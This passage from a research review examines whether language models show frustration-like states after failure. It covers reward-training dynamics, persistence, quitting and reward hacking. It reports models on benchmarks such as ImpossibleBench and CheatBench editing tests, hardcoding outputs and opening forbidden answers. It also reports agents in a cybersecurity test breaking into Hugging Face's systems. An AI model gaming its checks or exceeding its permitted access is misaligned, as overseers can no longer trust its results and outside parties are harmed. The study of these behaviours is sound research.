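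A large advantage does not guarantee that a behaviour will spread. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied problems that three small models initially solved less than 10% of the time. Depending on the model, 24% to 47% of these never earned a reward in training. Of the rest that they could classify, roughly half never improved, even though some answers to them had earned rewards. Chen, He and Zhao then arranged for every group of answers to each of these problems to have exactly one correct and seven wrong, which gives the correct answer an advantage of 2.65, but the models still did not improve on them. The updates from these problems pointed in different directions from the updates for other problems, so learning elsewhere did not carry over. The correct answers also often contained muddled reasoning. A cheat such as editing the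 tests works similarly on many tasks, so it may spread more easily than an isolated lucky answer, but their experiments did not include cheating.

With partial credit, eight failures may earn different rewards. The least bad failure then scores above the average, so training makes it more likely. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes this problem in an attempt to train a model away from bad outputs. The researchers sampled bad outputs and compared each one's reward with the average, and the model learned to produce outputs that were bad but not the worst. Using a much higher baseline than the average helped, because it made all the bad outputs less likely.

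### What these calculations leave out

Many developers add a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reward training. When all the advantages are zero, only this penalty contributes to the update, and it pulls the model back towards the reference. A habit learned from reward would then fade. This fading is closer to extinction than anything in the policy gradient, but the penalty would pull the same way if every answer succeeded. Zhu and colleagues note that developers of reasoning models often make this penalty very small or leave it out.

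Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation (Gupta and Joshi, 2026, *Checking the Checkers*). One success in eight then has an advantage of 0.875, while four successes have 0.5 each, so a lone cheat is still reinforced more strongly, though by a smaller margin than in standard GRPO. Another variant, DAPO, discards groups in which all the rewards are equal and samples new ones. Other methods try to learn from failed groups. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several, including one that bases advantages on how uncertain the model was about each token. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) has the model imitate a stronger model's correct answers on prompts where all its own answers fail. With these methods, a run of failures does change the model, in a direction that depends on the method.

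The prompts also share one set of weights, so training on some prompts can strengthen or weaken the model's behaviour on another, even if that prompt produces no update of its own. A habit might therefore fade after its reward stops because of what the model is learning on other prompts, and to an experimenter who tracked only the habit, this would look like ordinary extinction.

Algorithms that use a separate network to predict reward can also have an outdated baseline. Ruan and colleagues list several such methods from 2025 and 2026. Whether a model's behaviour persists after reward ends can therefore depend on the training algorithm, so a study of extinction in language models would need to report it.

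### Rewards that carry no information

If rewards are random, good and bad answers earn the same on average, so the expected update should again be zero. Yet when Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards in *Spurious Rewards*, its score on a mathematics benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The model often reasoned in computer code that it never ran, and training with such uninformative rewards raised the share of answers that did this from 65% to more than 90%. The same training often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

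A habit can grow stronger when reward no longer depends on it. An observer who saw only the behaviour might mistake this for a burst of effort, but the model was not disappointed, because it never receives its rewards as input.

Shao and colleagues attribute the growth to clipping, a safety limit on how far one round of training can change a probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can gain ten percentage points, while a token at 1% can gain only a fifth of a point. Clipping may therefore favour whatever the model already tends to do. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. They calculated that clipping altered only a small part of the update, and in their runs the scores often rose more without it. In their account, clipping makes the model's answers less varied, and whether that helps depends on how good its usual answers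 are. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, found that limiting increases in probability makes answers less varied, while limiting decreases makes them more varied, so lowering the probability of failed answers does not always widen exploration.

Another possible explanation is that the Qwen models had already seen the test problems in pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) raised this objection, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to layers of the network that retrieve memorised answers. Chen, Li and colleagues reply that a smaller Qwen model, which may have seen the same problems, did not improve in the same way. Under all these explanations, random reward mostly brings out something the model could already do.

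Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, removed the reward by giving every answer an advantage of 1, whether right or wrong. They compare their models to Tolman's rats, which learned their way around a maze before there was any food in it. A constant advantage should have no average effect, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 9.4% to 22.3%, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's rose from 49.0% to 52.0%. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping and the penalty for drifting from the reference model. They report the best average that each model reached, which makes the gains look larger, but the Llama gain is still large. The zero-update result is a good guide to what reward contributes, but not to the other effects of training.

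Rewards that are only partly random have a simpler effect. If a grader wrongly accepts a fraction $\rho^+$ of bad answers and wrongly rejects a fraction $\rho^-$ of good ones, the average difference in reward between a good answer and a bad one shrinks from 1 to

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

(This $J$ is a standard measure of a test's accuracy, not the average reward above.) Since only differences in reward matter, learning should slow in proportion. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and found roughly this effect when errors were random. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards on 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But a Llama model collapsed when the rewards on 30% of questions were wrong.

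Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more harmful. Egashira and colleagues used a grader that accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model's true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the grader made no errors. A model can learn to exploit a grader like that without being desperate, as long as it produces the word often enough for training to reinforce it.

### When the model can see that it has failed

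None of this yet explains behaviour within a single conversation, such as Claude's shortcut after failed tests or Gemma's growing distress. The weights were fixed in both cases, so an explanation based on training updates needs an extra step.

That step is to suppose that training taught the model what to do when it sees a failure. A coding agent's attempt is a series of actions, and each action depends on everything in view so far, including error messages. If $h_t$ is this history and $a_t$ is the next action, then

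$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t).$$

Ruan and colleagues trained agents on simulated household tasks. Each agent could see its whole interaction history and earned a single reward at the end of an attempt. Every token the agent wrote during the attempt received the same advantage, while text from the environment did not count towards the update. The agents therefore learned how to act after reading failure messages, not how to produce them.

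Suppose that eight attempts at an impossible coding task begin with the same two honest fixes, and both fail. Seven attempts then try a third honest fix, and one edits the tests and passes. At the shared steps, the advantages add up to 2.65 − 7 × 0.38, which is zero apart from rounding. The two honest fixes become neither more nor less likely. What changes is the model's behaviour after the second failure, where editing the tests becomes more likely. (Real attempts rarely begin identically, but similar beginnings would mostly cancel out in the same way.)

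After enough training of this kind, a model with fixed weights would work honestly at first and cheat after two failed tests. The failures would only be a cue for a response that had been rewarded before, though someone watching might conclude that the model's frustration had built up. The students who had learned to press more gently whenever a point failed to arrive behaved in much the same way. The same process would produce persistence if training rewarded repeated attempts, or an honest report that the task was impossible if training rewarded that.

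Reward training explains the cheating better than the distress. It is hard to see how Gemma's outbursts could have helped it earn a reward for a correct answer, and pretrained models showed some of the same distress. Explaining the distress without frustration therefore requires the further claim that models imitate how people write after failing. The explanation also has to account for the steering experiments, in which adding the desperation direction made Claude cheat more. Perhaps that direction represents how badly a task is going, and training linked cheating to it as it might link cheating to an error message. But then the model does have an internal state that rises with failure and affects its behaviour, and the disagreement is mostly about how the state came to have that effect.

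The bigger weakness is that this explanation can fit almost any result. Developers publish little about which attempts earned reward in training, so one can suppose that training rewarded whatever a model does after failure. To test this, researchers would have to control the reward history. They could train two copies of a model on tasks with the same number of visible failures, rewarding one copy for persisting and the other for stopping and reporting the problem. If reward history is the whole explanation, the two copies should react in opposite ways to the same failed test, including on kinds of task absent from their training.

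## Do models try harder, keep going or give up after failure?

A frustration-like state or a history of reward could make a model try again after a failure, but in different patterns. A frustration-like state should make the model respond more vigorously after a failure than after a success, as a rat does after finding an empty goal box, even if training has never rewarded extra effort. If reward history is the whole explanation, the model should make extra effort only where training has rewarded it. Most of the evidence is about persistence, because vigour is hard to measure in a language model.

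### What could count as vigour

A rat can run faster down the same alley or press the same lever harder. A language model's tokens have no force, and the speed at which it produces them depends mostly on the hardware. Researchers therefore have to measure how much the model does, for example by the length of its reasoning, the number of tool calls it makes (requests to run a command or a search), or the number of attempts it makes in one turn.

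Reasoning may get longer after a failure simply because the model has an error message to interpret. A model can also reason more while making fewer attempts. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave models a search tool that returned irrelevant text. Qwen3-32B gave up searching and answered from memory on 11% of questions in its ordinary mode and on 97% in its reasoning mode. Whether it tried harder in reasoning mode therefore depends on whether effort is measured by reasoning or by searches.

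Counting tool calls raises a different problem because success usually ends the task. Amsel and Roussel could compare running speeds because their rats ran the second runway whether or not they had found food in the first box. A coding model usually stops once its tests pass, so failed tasks will contain more attempts even if failure doesn't make the model try harder. Attempts per turn come closer to a response rate, but a model may send several calls at once just because they don't depend on each other.

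Retries can also come from copying. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) found that six small models became more likely to repeat a failed call when the call and its error message were added to their input, which most agent software does to help models avoid repeating mistakes. The average probability of choosing the call from four candidate actions rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. When Gumaan replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that didn't reveal whether the call had failed, 83% of the effect remained, which indicates that the models were mostly copying text from their input. Deleting the failed call from the input made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, since a model given the same input again tends to produce the same action. The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the larger ones copied less.

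Sometimes the software around the model causes the retries. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) confirmed 68 endless-loop faults in a search of 6,549 agent projects. In one, a planner kept calling its model until it got a plan in the right format. The order of options in a prompt can also affect whether a model chooses to retry. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) asked models what to do after a tool call timed out. When the prompt was vague about what the tool guaranteed, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often if "retry" was listed first.

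### No study has measured a burst

To demonstrate an extinction burst, a study would need to show that a behaviour had been earning reward, that it rose above its earlier level when the reward stopped, and that it then declined. No study of language models has yet shown all three. Most experiments on failing models use a tool that never works, so they have no rewarded level of behaviour to compare with.

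Zhang and colleagues came closest within a single task. In one condition, the search tool worked for the first two searches and then failed. But the model could make only one search per step, so it could not search faster after the failure. The researchers measured when it stopped.

*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) describes the closest thing to a burst during training. Small models were learning tasks such as shopping on a simulated website, and when their reward stopped improving, their outputs suddenly became much less predictable. This is more like the variable behavior of animals in extinction than like extra effort, and nobody had withheld the reward. In some runs the reward collapsed after the outputs became less predictable, so the change may only be a sign of unstable training.

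Shahan's account predicts no burst in a model, so a burst there would be better evidence of frustration, or of learned effort, than the same burst in a rat.

### Keeping going with a broken tool

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an extreme case of persistence. The model had to answer a simple question with a command-line tool that returned no output. It made 847 attempts, using increasingly strange workarounds, such as writing its output into file names, and added the code comment "This is getting desperate". The "frustrated" reading peaked while the first dozen commands were failing, but the model made hundreds more attempts after that. The "desperate" reading built up gradually and then fluctuated, so desperation is more likely than frustration to be what kept the model going.

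A second transcript makes that less convincing. Anthropic asked the model to prove an inequality that could not be proved. The "desperate" reading rose as the model said it was giving up but carried on, then dropped when the model settled for proving a trivial special case. The model still went over that case 56 times, and the reading spiked only briefly, when the model doubted the approach would work. Anthropic chose both transcripts as illustrations, so they don't show how common such persistence is.

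Santana and Vico (2026) studied repeated failure more systematically in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*. They gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, 50 tasks with a command-line tool that always returned an error. Once the model had made at least five attempts and its uncertainty about the next token had risen well above its starting level, they added a message to its input. They ran each task under six conditions, for 300 episodes in all.

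| Message | Average attempts | Episodes abandoned (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 4 |
| Technical advice, impersonal | 33.4 | 4 |
| Technical advice, first person | 32.7 | 6 |
| Reassurance, impersonal | 31.0 | 7 |
| Reassurance, first person | 26.7 | 18 |
| Reassurance, first person, with the words scrambled | 33.3 | 4 |

The technical messages suggested that permissions might be the problem and that the model could try another approach. The reassuring ones acknowledged the difficulty and told the model that it was not to blame and could stop. The first-person version of the reassurance opened with "I can see you're having difficulty", while the impersonal version made the same points as a system notice. Only the first-person reassurance clearly changed what the model did. It accounted for 18 of the 43 abandoned episodes, and in all 43 the model ended with a coherent message.

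Santana and Vico also trained probes for eight emotions. Both reassuring messages lowered the "desperate" and "frustrated" readings compared with technical advice, but the impersonal one hardly increased quitting, so a calmer reading was not enough to make the model stop. The probes may also be unreliable here, because Santana and Vico trained them on short stories but applied them to a model using a tool.

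Santana and Vico suggest that the model responded to being addressed by someone. A simpler explanation is that the first-person reassurance gave it clearer permission to stop. The technical messages never mentioned stopping, and the reassurance's "You can stop if you want" is more direct than the system notice's "The option to stop is available". They acknowledge that this difference in directness could explain part of the result.

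The model almost never reward hacked in any condition. It may have been too limited to find a way around the tool, so this result is weak evidence about larger models.

### Does a longer run of failures matter?

In these experiments, failures accumulate as time passes, so a change in behaviour could be a reaction to either. Zhang and colleagues separated the two by comparing agents at the same step. Each agent could search or answer, up to a limit of eight actions, and judged whether each search result was useful. Their measure is

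$$\Delta = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{all results useless}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{latest useless, an earlier one useful}).$$

$\Delta$ is positive if an agent stops searching because failures have accumulated, and zero if it stops after a fixed number of steps.

When a source never worked, every model whose judgements the researchers recorded labelled 97% to 100% of its results useless. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of the 284 questions where this happened, although it got 114 right when the software made it answer at that point.

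$\Delta$ was negative for all four open-weight models, perhaps partly because an agent with one useful result has more reason to answer. A further analysis that controlled for this found that each additional useless result lowered the smaller models' chance of answering by only one or two percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose stopping partly tracked the failures without help.

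When its source failed, Search-R1, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to use a search tool, answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and searched until its limit on 45%. A longer failure made no clear difference to when it stopped. Deadlines had a much larger effect. Smaller models told they had eight actions mostly answered on the eighth, or on the sixteenth when the limit was sixteen.

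A long run of failures did very little to make these agents try harder or eventually quit, as it should have if frustration built up with each failure. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the agents' internal states, so a frustration-like state may have been present, but it did not determine when most of these agents stopped.

### When models quit early

Other models give up quickly. In *Separating cheating and aversion in task gaming*, Qwen3-Coder-30B had to add an automatic check to a small program, fix any errors the check found, and save its work. The program already contained 10, 51 or 258 errors. With 10 errors, the model quit without saving in 58 of 100 runs, after a median of 56 steps. With 258 errors, it quit in 76 runs, after a median of 17 steps, and in 71 of those it had not edited anything.

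The model attempted a genuine repair of the 258 errors far more often when the prompt offered credit for each error fixed. It began one in 41 of 100 runs, compared with 1 of 100 when the prompt offered credit only for a complete solution. The model faced the same errors in both versions and never received any credit, so a reaction to failure cannot explain the difference. Animals also work harder for better terms, but the model did so in response to a sentence about grading alone.

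Models also differ a good deal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that GPT-5 stuck with its goals longer than people did, whereas Centaur switched sooner than the task required. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026) tested whether models could reach a target Wikipedia page by following links. On medium-difficulty tasks, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B went in circles equally often, but Kimi K2 recovered in 29% of these cases and Llama in 17%.

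A model can loop and give up at the same time. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counted how often two unnamed models made exactly the same tool call at least three turns in a row. One did so in 28.9% of samples, and the other, which gave up more often, in 12.4%. In one example, the model that looped more wrote "I am giving up" on consecutive turns, which would look like persistence if persistence were measured by the number of turns.

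*Agon* (2026) describes an automated research system whose developers complain that it abandons an idea after one negative result, while a cat will work at a locked food container for 20 days. They blame the system's lack of motivation. This is an anecdote, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that failure generally makes models try harder.

### Reward training makes small models decisive

Comparisons between commercial models cannot show what reward training contributes. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on 9 million text games. In a typical game, a locked chest blocks the exit and the player has a key and a hammer. The key opens a normal chest 80% of the time, but a few chests have a changed lock, and on those only the hammer works. A failed attempt always produces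 the word "nothing", whether the cause is bad luck or a changed lock.

If a share $v$ of the locks have changed, the probability that this one has changed after $k$ failures with the key is

$$\pi(k) = \frac{v}{v + (1-v)\,0.2^k}.$$

When 5% of locks have changed, this probability is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. A player with only one attempt left should still use the key after one failure. After two, the player should switch to the hammer, which will work 57% of the time, compared with about 34% for the key (0.43 × 0.8).

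A scripted player generated the training games, switching to the hammer with probability $\pi(k)$ after each failure, and the models learned to do almost exactly the same. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then trained them further with a form of GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time. They measured willingness to switch as the model's probability for the hammer divided by its combined probability for the hammer and the key. They read these probabilities directly, so the measurements did not depend on a sample of games.

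| Locks changed | Failures so far | Better tool | Chose hammer before reward training | Chose hammer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | Key | 22% | 10% |
| 5% | 2 | Hammer | 56% | 77% |
| 30% | 1 | Hammer | 67% | 84% |

Reward training made the models more likely to choose whichever tool was better, even though the key earned most of the rewards. They became more likely to keep trying the key when one failure was probably bad luck, and less likely to when the evidence favoured a changed lock. Their training text had a vocabulary of 108 tokens and contained only game moves, so both persistence and switching can develop without frustration picked up from human writing.

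The exception came when the training games rarely showed the scripted player switching in time. If it switched in 1 of every 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 models trained with small groups of attempts learned to switch. If it switched in 1 of every 232 or less often, none of 90 did. Those models hardly ever tried the hammer, so its successes were too rare to reinforce, while the key kept earning rewards. Reward training made them even less likely to switch, cutting the small probability they had given to the hammer by a quarter to a half.

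Of 210 training runs near the boundary, 138 learned to switch tools for none of the nine obstacles tested, 53 for all nine, and only 19 for some. In one successful run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles during reward training, but its probability of switching there still rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned a general rule about what to do when the usual tool fails.

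Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict how likely a run was to succeed before it began. If $q_i$ is the chance that one attempt at problem $i$ switches and wins, and each group contains $N$ attempts, the expected number of groups with at least one such success is

$$\sum_i \left[1 - (1-q_i)^N\right].$$

A run had an even chance of learning to switch with about 35 successful groups, and a nine in ten chance with about 80. This explains why large groups did worse with the same total of 102,400 attempts. Groups of 256 cover only 400 problems, and with 5% of locks changed, only about 20 of those could reward switching. One of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 256, compared with 9 of 10 with groups of four. With enough practice, runs could also learn to switch when switching was rare. At the 1 in 232 level, 15 of 20 runs succeeded with four or eight times as many attempts.

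The largest of these models had 85 million parameters, and the threshold of 35 applies only to this game and training method. The game also tests which tool a model chooses. It doesn't measure how hard the model tries or give it an option to admit defeat. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues gave a version of the game to OLMo-3-7B, a model trained on ordinary text. After one failure, it switched tools 95% of the time when its expectation about the usual tool was weak and 74% when it was strong. They could not train it with rewards because it did not play whole games reliably enough.

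### Persistence as a default

Training may rarely reward commercial models for admitting defeat. The forum post *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* makes a similar argument. Many training tasks have no user to report back to. A model that has run out of honest ideas could stop and say it is stuck, but it would never earn a reward for doing so. Over enough such tasks, the model could learn never to stop.

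Developers can add tasks that reward giving up, such as a request to fix code in a folder that doesn't exist. But the model would discover that problem almost immediately. If no task rewards it for reporting failure after hours of work, it could learn to give up early or not at all. Different companies build these tasks and may disagree about when a model should ask a question, refuse or admit that it is stuck. If a model can't find a consistent rule, working on the task is the safest default. The post's author believes that the simulated users in training are often careless and inconsistent with one another, but admits to having no direct evidence.

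GRPO would produce this default only when at least one attempt in a group succeeds, because the failed attempts then get a negative advantage. That includes any that stopped to report a problem honestly. Tasks at the edge of a model's ability produce many groups with both successes and failures.

Search-R1 tends to stop after one or two searches or continue to its limit, which looks a little like the early-or-never pattern. Qwen3-Coder's early quitting could fit a rule of stopping early, but not one of never stopping. Testing the argument properly would require varying how consistently training rewards a model for admitting defeat. The chest experiments suggest that consistent rewards could work well, since the models that learned to switch did so in every game, but all the games rewarded switching on the same terms.

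Some evidence suggests that reward affects whether models give up. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained models with a separate reward for answering "I don't know", and changing the size of that reward shifted the balance between correct and invented answers. The questions had short answers, so the models had little work to abandon.

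Behaviour on long tasks can also change quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a test of whether models given difficult or impossible tasks go beyond the target they have permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Training a capable model therefore does not always produce persistence that ignores limits, but the test does not show whether Astra gave up sooner or kept trying within its limits.

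## Does a frustration-like state lead models to cheat?

A model that neither quits nor finds an honest solution may cheat. In July 2026, agents taking an OpenAI cybersecurity test reached the public internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to raise their scores (Ozer and Nti, 2026, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*). A frustration-like state and reward history are two possible explanations for cheating, and both predict more of it after failure. If a frustration-like state is responsible, strengthening or weakening it should change how often a model cheats, even with the same task and failures. If reward history is the whole explanation, a model should cheat when it has learned that cheating earns reward and honest work seems unlikely to.

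These are hard to tell apart because each failure is also evidence that the task is impossible. Suppose that 20% of coding tasks have tests that no honest program can pass, and that each honest attempt at the other tasks passes half the time. By the same calculation as for the locked chests, the probability that a task is impossible is about 67% after three failures and above 99% after ten. For a model optimizing only for passing the tests, there is therefore more reason to cheat after each failure, even without any distress. The honest response is to report that the task is impossible, but that doesn't make the tests pass. To show that distress matters, a study has to change the distress while holding the evidence constant, or the other way round.

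### Tasks that tempt a model to cheat

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, took existing coding tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. They either changed the expected answer in one test or kept the original test and added another that required a different answer. A program that follows the instructions cannot pass either version, so every pass counts as cheating.

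The models had instructions not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one. GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of tasks from real software projects when two tests conflicted, and on 76% when one test had the wrong answer. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote programs that checked for the test's input and returned the output needed to pass. One of GPT-5's programs created a value that counted as equal to any text, so it matched two different answers at once.

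An impossible task can make it unclear what the user wants. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues avoided this problem with a forbidden answer function. They gave models competition programming problems that could be solved honestly, along with a function that returned the answer, and told the models to solve the problems themselves.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of work, including mathematics, games and protein design. Each task makes clear that the user expects honest work, for example through a job interview setting, and includes a clue to where the model could find an answer. Seeing the clue doesn't count as cheating, but opening the answer usually does. In the business task, a model prepares a document for a client and can submit it to an automatic reviewer any number of times. The reviewer rates every readable document below a competitor's unless the two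 are almost identical.

Cheating scores, averaged over ten kinds of task, ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. In one run, Claude Opus 5 had seven protein designs rejected, wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's designs, and opened them in its next action. A single run isn't enough to tell whether the rejections made the difference.

### Does failure itself increase cheating?

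On ImpossibleBench, letting models submit several times and telling them which tests had failed raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. So most of the cheating did not depend on a series of rejected submissions. But many of the models could run the tests before submitting, so they may already have seen plenty of failures.

Ozer and Nti compared the effects of repeated failure and criticism with those of a threat of shutdown. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. Three other models, GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus, cheated in 68% of episodes without added pressure, 86% with repeated failure and criticism, and 67% with a threat of shutdown.

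A threat of shutdown is plausibly at least as distressing as criticism, but it gives no information about whether an honest program can pass. The result therefore fits better with failure affecting models through the information it provides than through distress. This evidence is only suggestive, because Ozer and Nti noticed the difference after seeing the data. Their preregistered analysis combined the two kinds of pressure, and its result was no longer statistically significant after correction for testing several hypotheses. They also took no measurements inside the models, so the threat may not have produced anything like desperation.

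*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. Five models played text games such as Wordle, with access to files that included a hidden solution and a copy of the game's code with an exploitable bug. They generally cheated more as the games became harder, for example when Wordle allowed fewer guesses. Telling them that their existence depended on winning made little difference, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated less. Unlike a threat, a harder game makes honest play less likely to succeed. But a harder game also brings more failures, so difficulty alone can't separate the two readings.

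Difficulty had the opposite effect on ImpossibleBench, where models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model may need to understand the code before it can cheat, which takes longer on a hard task. Every task was impossible, so honest work could not succeed regardless of the original difficulty.

A model can also learn from the prompt alone that honest work is unlikely to succeed. In a chess test by Dean Valentine, models could cheat by consulting a chess program. One sentence of the prompt said that the test measured whether a model could beat the best chess algorithms. When Phan and colleagues changed that sentence to refer to playing against "other players", GPT-6 Astra's cheating fell from 90% of 20 games to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 30% to none. The original wording therefore made cheating more common without adding any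 failures. Their explanation is that an obviously impossible goal leaves a model unclear about what it is supposed to do.

### How much depends on the instructions

In their coding experiment, Ozer and Nti told models to follow the written specification, but also that a task would be accepted when all the tests passed, which conflicted when a test contradicted the specification. They later added a sentence saying that the specification took priority, and that the model should leave a contradictory test failing and report it. None of the seven models then cheated in 280 episodes, half of which included the pressure of repeated failure. Without that sentence, five of the seven had cheated in 65% to 100% of episodes.

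This result doesn't show whether distress or information from the failures led the models to cheat, since the added sentence removed neither the failures nor whatever state they produced. It does show that any such state was too weak to override a clear instruction on these small tasks. In 97% of the episodes in which they cheated, the models recognised in their reasoning that the test contradicted the specification, and in 34% they called their own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating.

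On CheatBench, adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompt reduced GPT-6 Astra's average score from 47% to 3%, but reduced Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 75% to 59%. So the effect of a plain instruction varies a lot between models.

Letting models stop can also reduce cheating. In the usual version of ImpossibleBench, models had to continue for a fixed number of turns. When Zhong and colleagues let them end a run by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. This result fits a frustration-like state, since a frustrated person might also take a way out. It also fits the explanation that the models had learned to prefer any accepted way of finishing.

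### A reading that rises before a cheat

The experiments so far infer a model's state from its situation. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues measured that state directly, using the task-badness direction. They had each of three models write stories about 50 tasks, such as tuning a neglected piano and recovering data from a corrupted backup. The prompts asked for facts about the work and ruled out emotional language and statements about how the task was going. None of the 1,774 stories contained examples of cheating. To get the direction, they subtracted the average activation for stories of tasks going well from the average for stories of tasks going badly.

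If $v$ is this direction, scaled to length 1, and $a$ is a model's activation at some point, then the reading is

$$r = 100 \times \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert a \rVert},$$

which gives the part of the activation that lies along $v$ as a percentage of the activation's length. As described earlier, the reading rises with the number of reported failures until about ten. A belief that the task is impossible would level off too, once a few more failures could hardly make it any stronger.

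They then took readings while Qwen3.6-27B worked on ImpossibleBench, comparing 48 runs in which it cheated with 48 in which it failed honestly. In the cheating runs, the reading rose from 3.8% to 6.1% over the ten turns before the first edit to a test file, while it rose by only 0.2 points over comparable turns in the honest runs. The groups began to differ about five turns before the cheat.

The reading peaked at 6.5% on the turn after the edit, when Qwen was reasoning about changing files it had been told to leave alone. It fell to 0.8% over the last three turns, close to the level on a solvable task. In the honest runs it stayed high to the end, at 5.6%. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues describe cheating as relieving the pressure, and they worry that rewarding it in training could strengthen the link between pressure and cheating. But editing the tests also makes them pass, so a reading that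 only tracked how badly the task was going would fall at the same point. The fall is therefore not evidence of distress in particular.

No level of the reading meant that Qwen would cheat, since 73% of the honest runs at some point reached the level at which the other runs cheated. The change within a run was more informative. In random pairs of one cheating run and one honest run, the cheating run had the larger rise 77% of the time.

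The pattern was weaker in the other models. Gemma-4-31B showed a smaller rise on ImpossibleBench. In the business task from CheatBench, its readings in cheating and honest runs differed only at the moment of cheating. In most of the cheating runs, it opened the competitor's document after at most one rejection, which left little time for pressure to build. GPT-OSS-20B had high readings whenever it was failing at the problems with a forbidden answer function, whether or not it went on to cheat.

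### Changing the state without changing the task

Steering offers a better way to separate distress from information, because it changes a model's activations while the task and the test results stay the same. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues replaced each activation $a$ with

$$a' = a + \alpha \lVert a \rVert v,$$

so a dose of $\alpha = -0.25$ subtracts task badness equal to a quarter of the activation's length. On one impossible task, Qwen cheated 97% of the time without steering. The rate fell to 83% at half this dose and 39% at the full dose. Because there was almost no room for the first task's rate to rise, they used another task, on which Qwen normally cheated 41% of the time, to test the effect of adding task badness. The rate rose to 75% at a dose of +0.125 and 87% at +0.25.

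They also subtracted other directions on the first task, all at the same dose of −0.25.

| Direction subtracted | Cheating rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 97 |
| Nostalgia | 83 |
| Task impossibility | 80 |
| Hard task, but progressing | 77 |
| Desperation | 64 |
| Task badness | 39 |
| Task badness, mood part only | 33 |
| Task badness, remainder only | 70 |

A random direction did not change the cheating rate. Subtracting the task-badness direction reduced cheating more than subtracting the desperation direction, which Anthropic had used to change Claude's cheating. On the other task, adding task badness or desperation had similar effects, with cheating rates of 87% and 83%.

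The last two rows come from splitting the task-badness direction in two. The mood part is whatever overlaps with directions for 53 emotions, and it most resembles a blend of desperation, shame, frustration and being overwhelmed. The remainder partly resembles the task-impossibility direction. If Qwen cheated only because it had concluded that honest work was hopeless, subtracting task impossibility or the remainder should have had a larger effect than subtracting the mood part. In fact, subtracting the mood part had a much larger effect. The split is not clean, because stories about desperate people usually also describe things going wrong, so the emotion directions may also contain some information about failure.

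Qwen's responses support the same conclusion. At doses between −0.25 and +0.25, it always recognised that the tests were impossible to satisfy, yet its cheating rate changed greatly. With task badness subtracted, the runs that stayed honest kept submitting fixes until they reached the limit, and the runs that still cheated did so later, at a median of turn 62 instead of 45. With task badness added, Qwen abandoned honest fixes sooner and wrote more about going in circles. This is the best evidence that something other than knowledge of the impossible tests affects cheating, but it isn't conclusive, because Qwen could recognise the contradiction at every dose and still vary in how likely it thought the next fix was to work.

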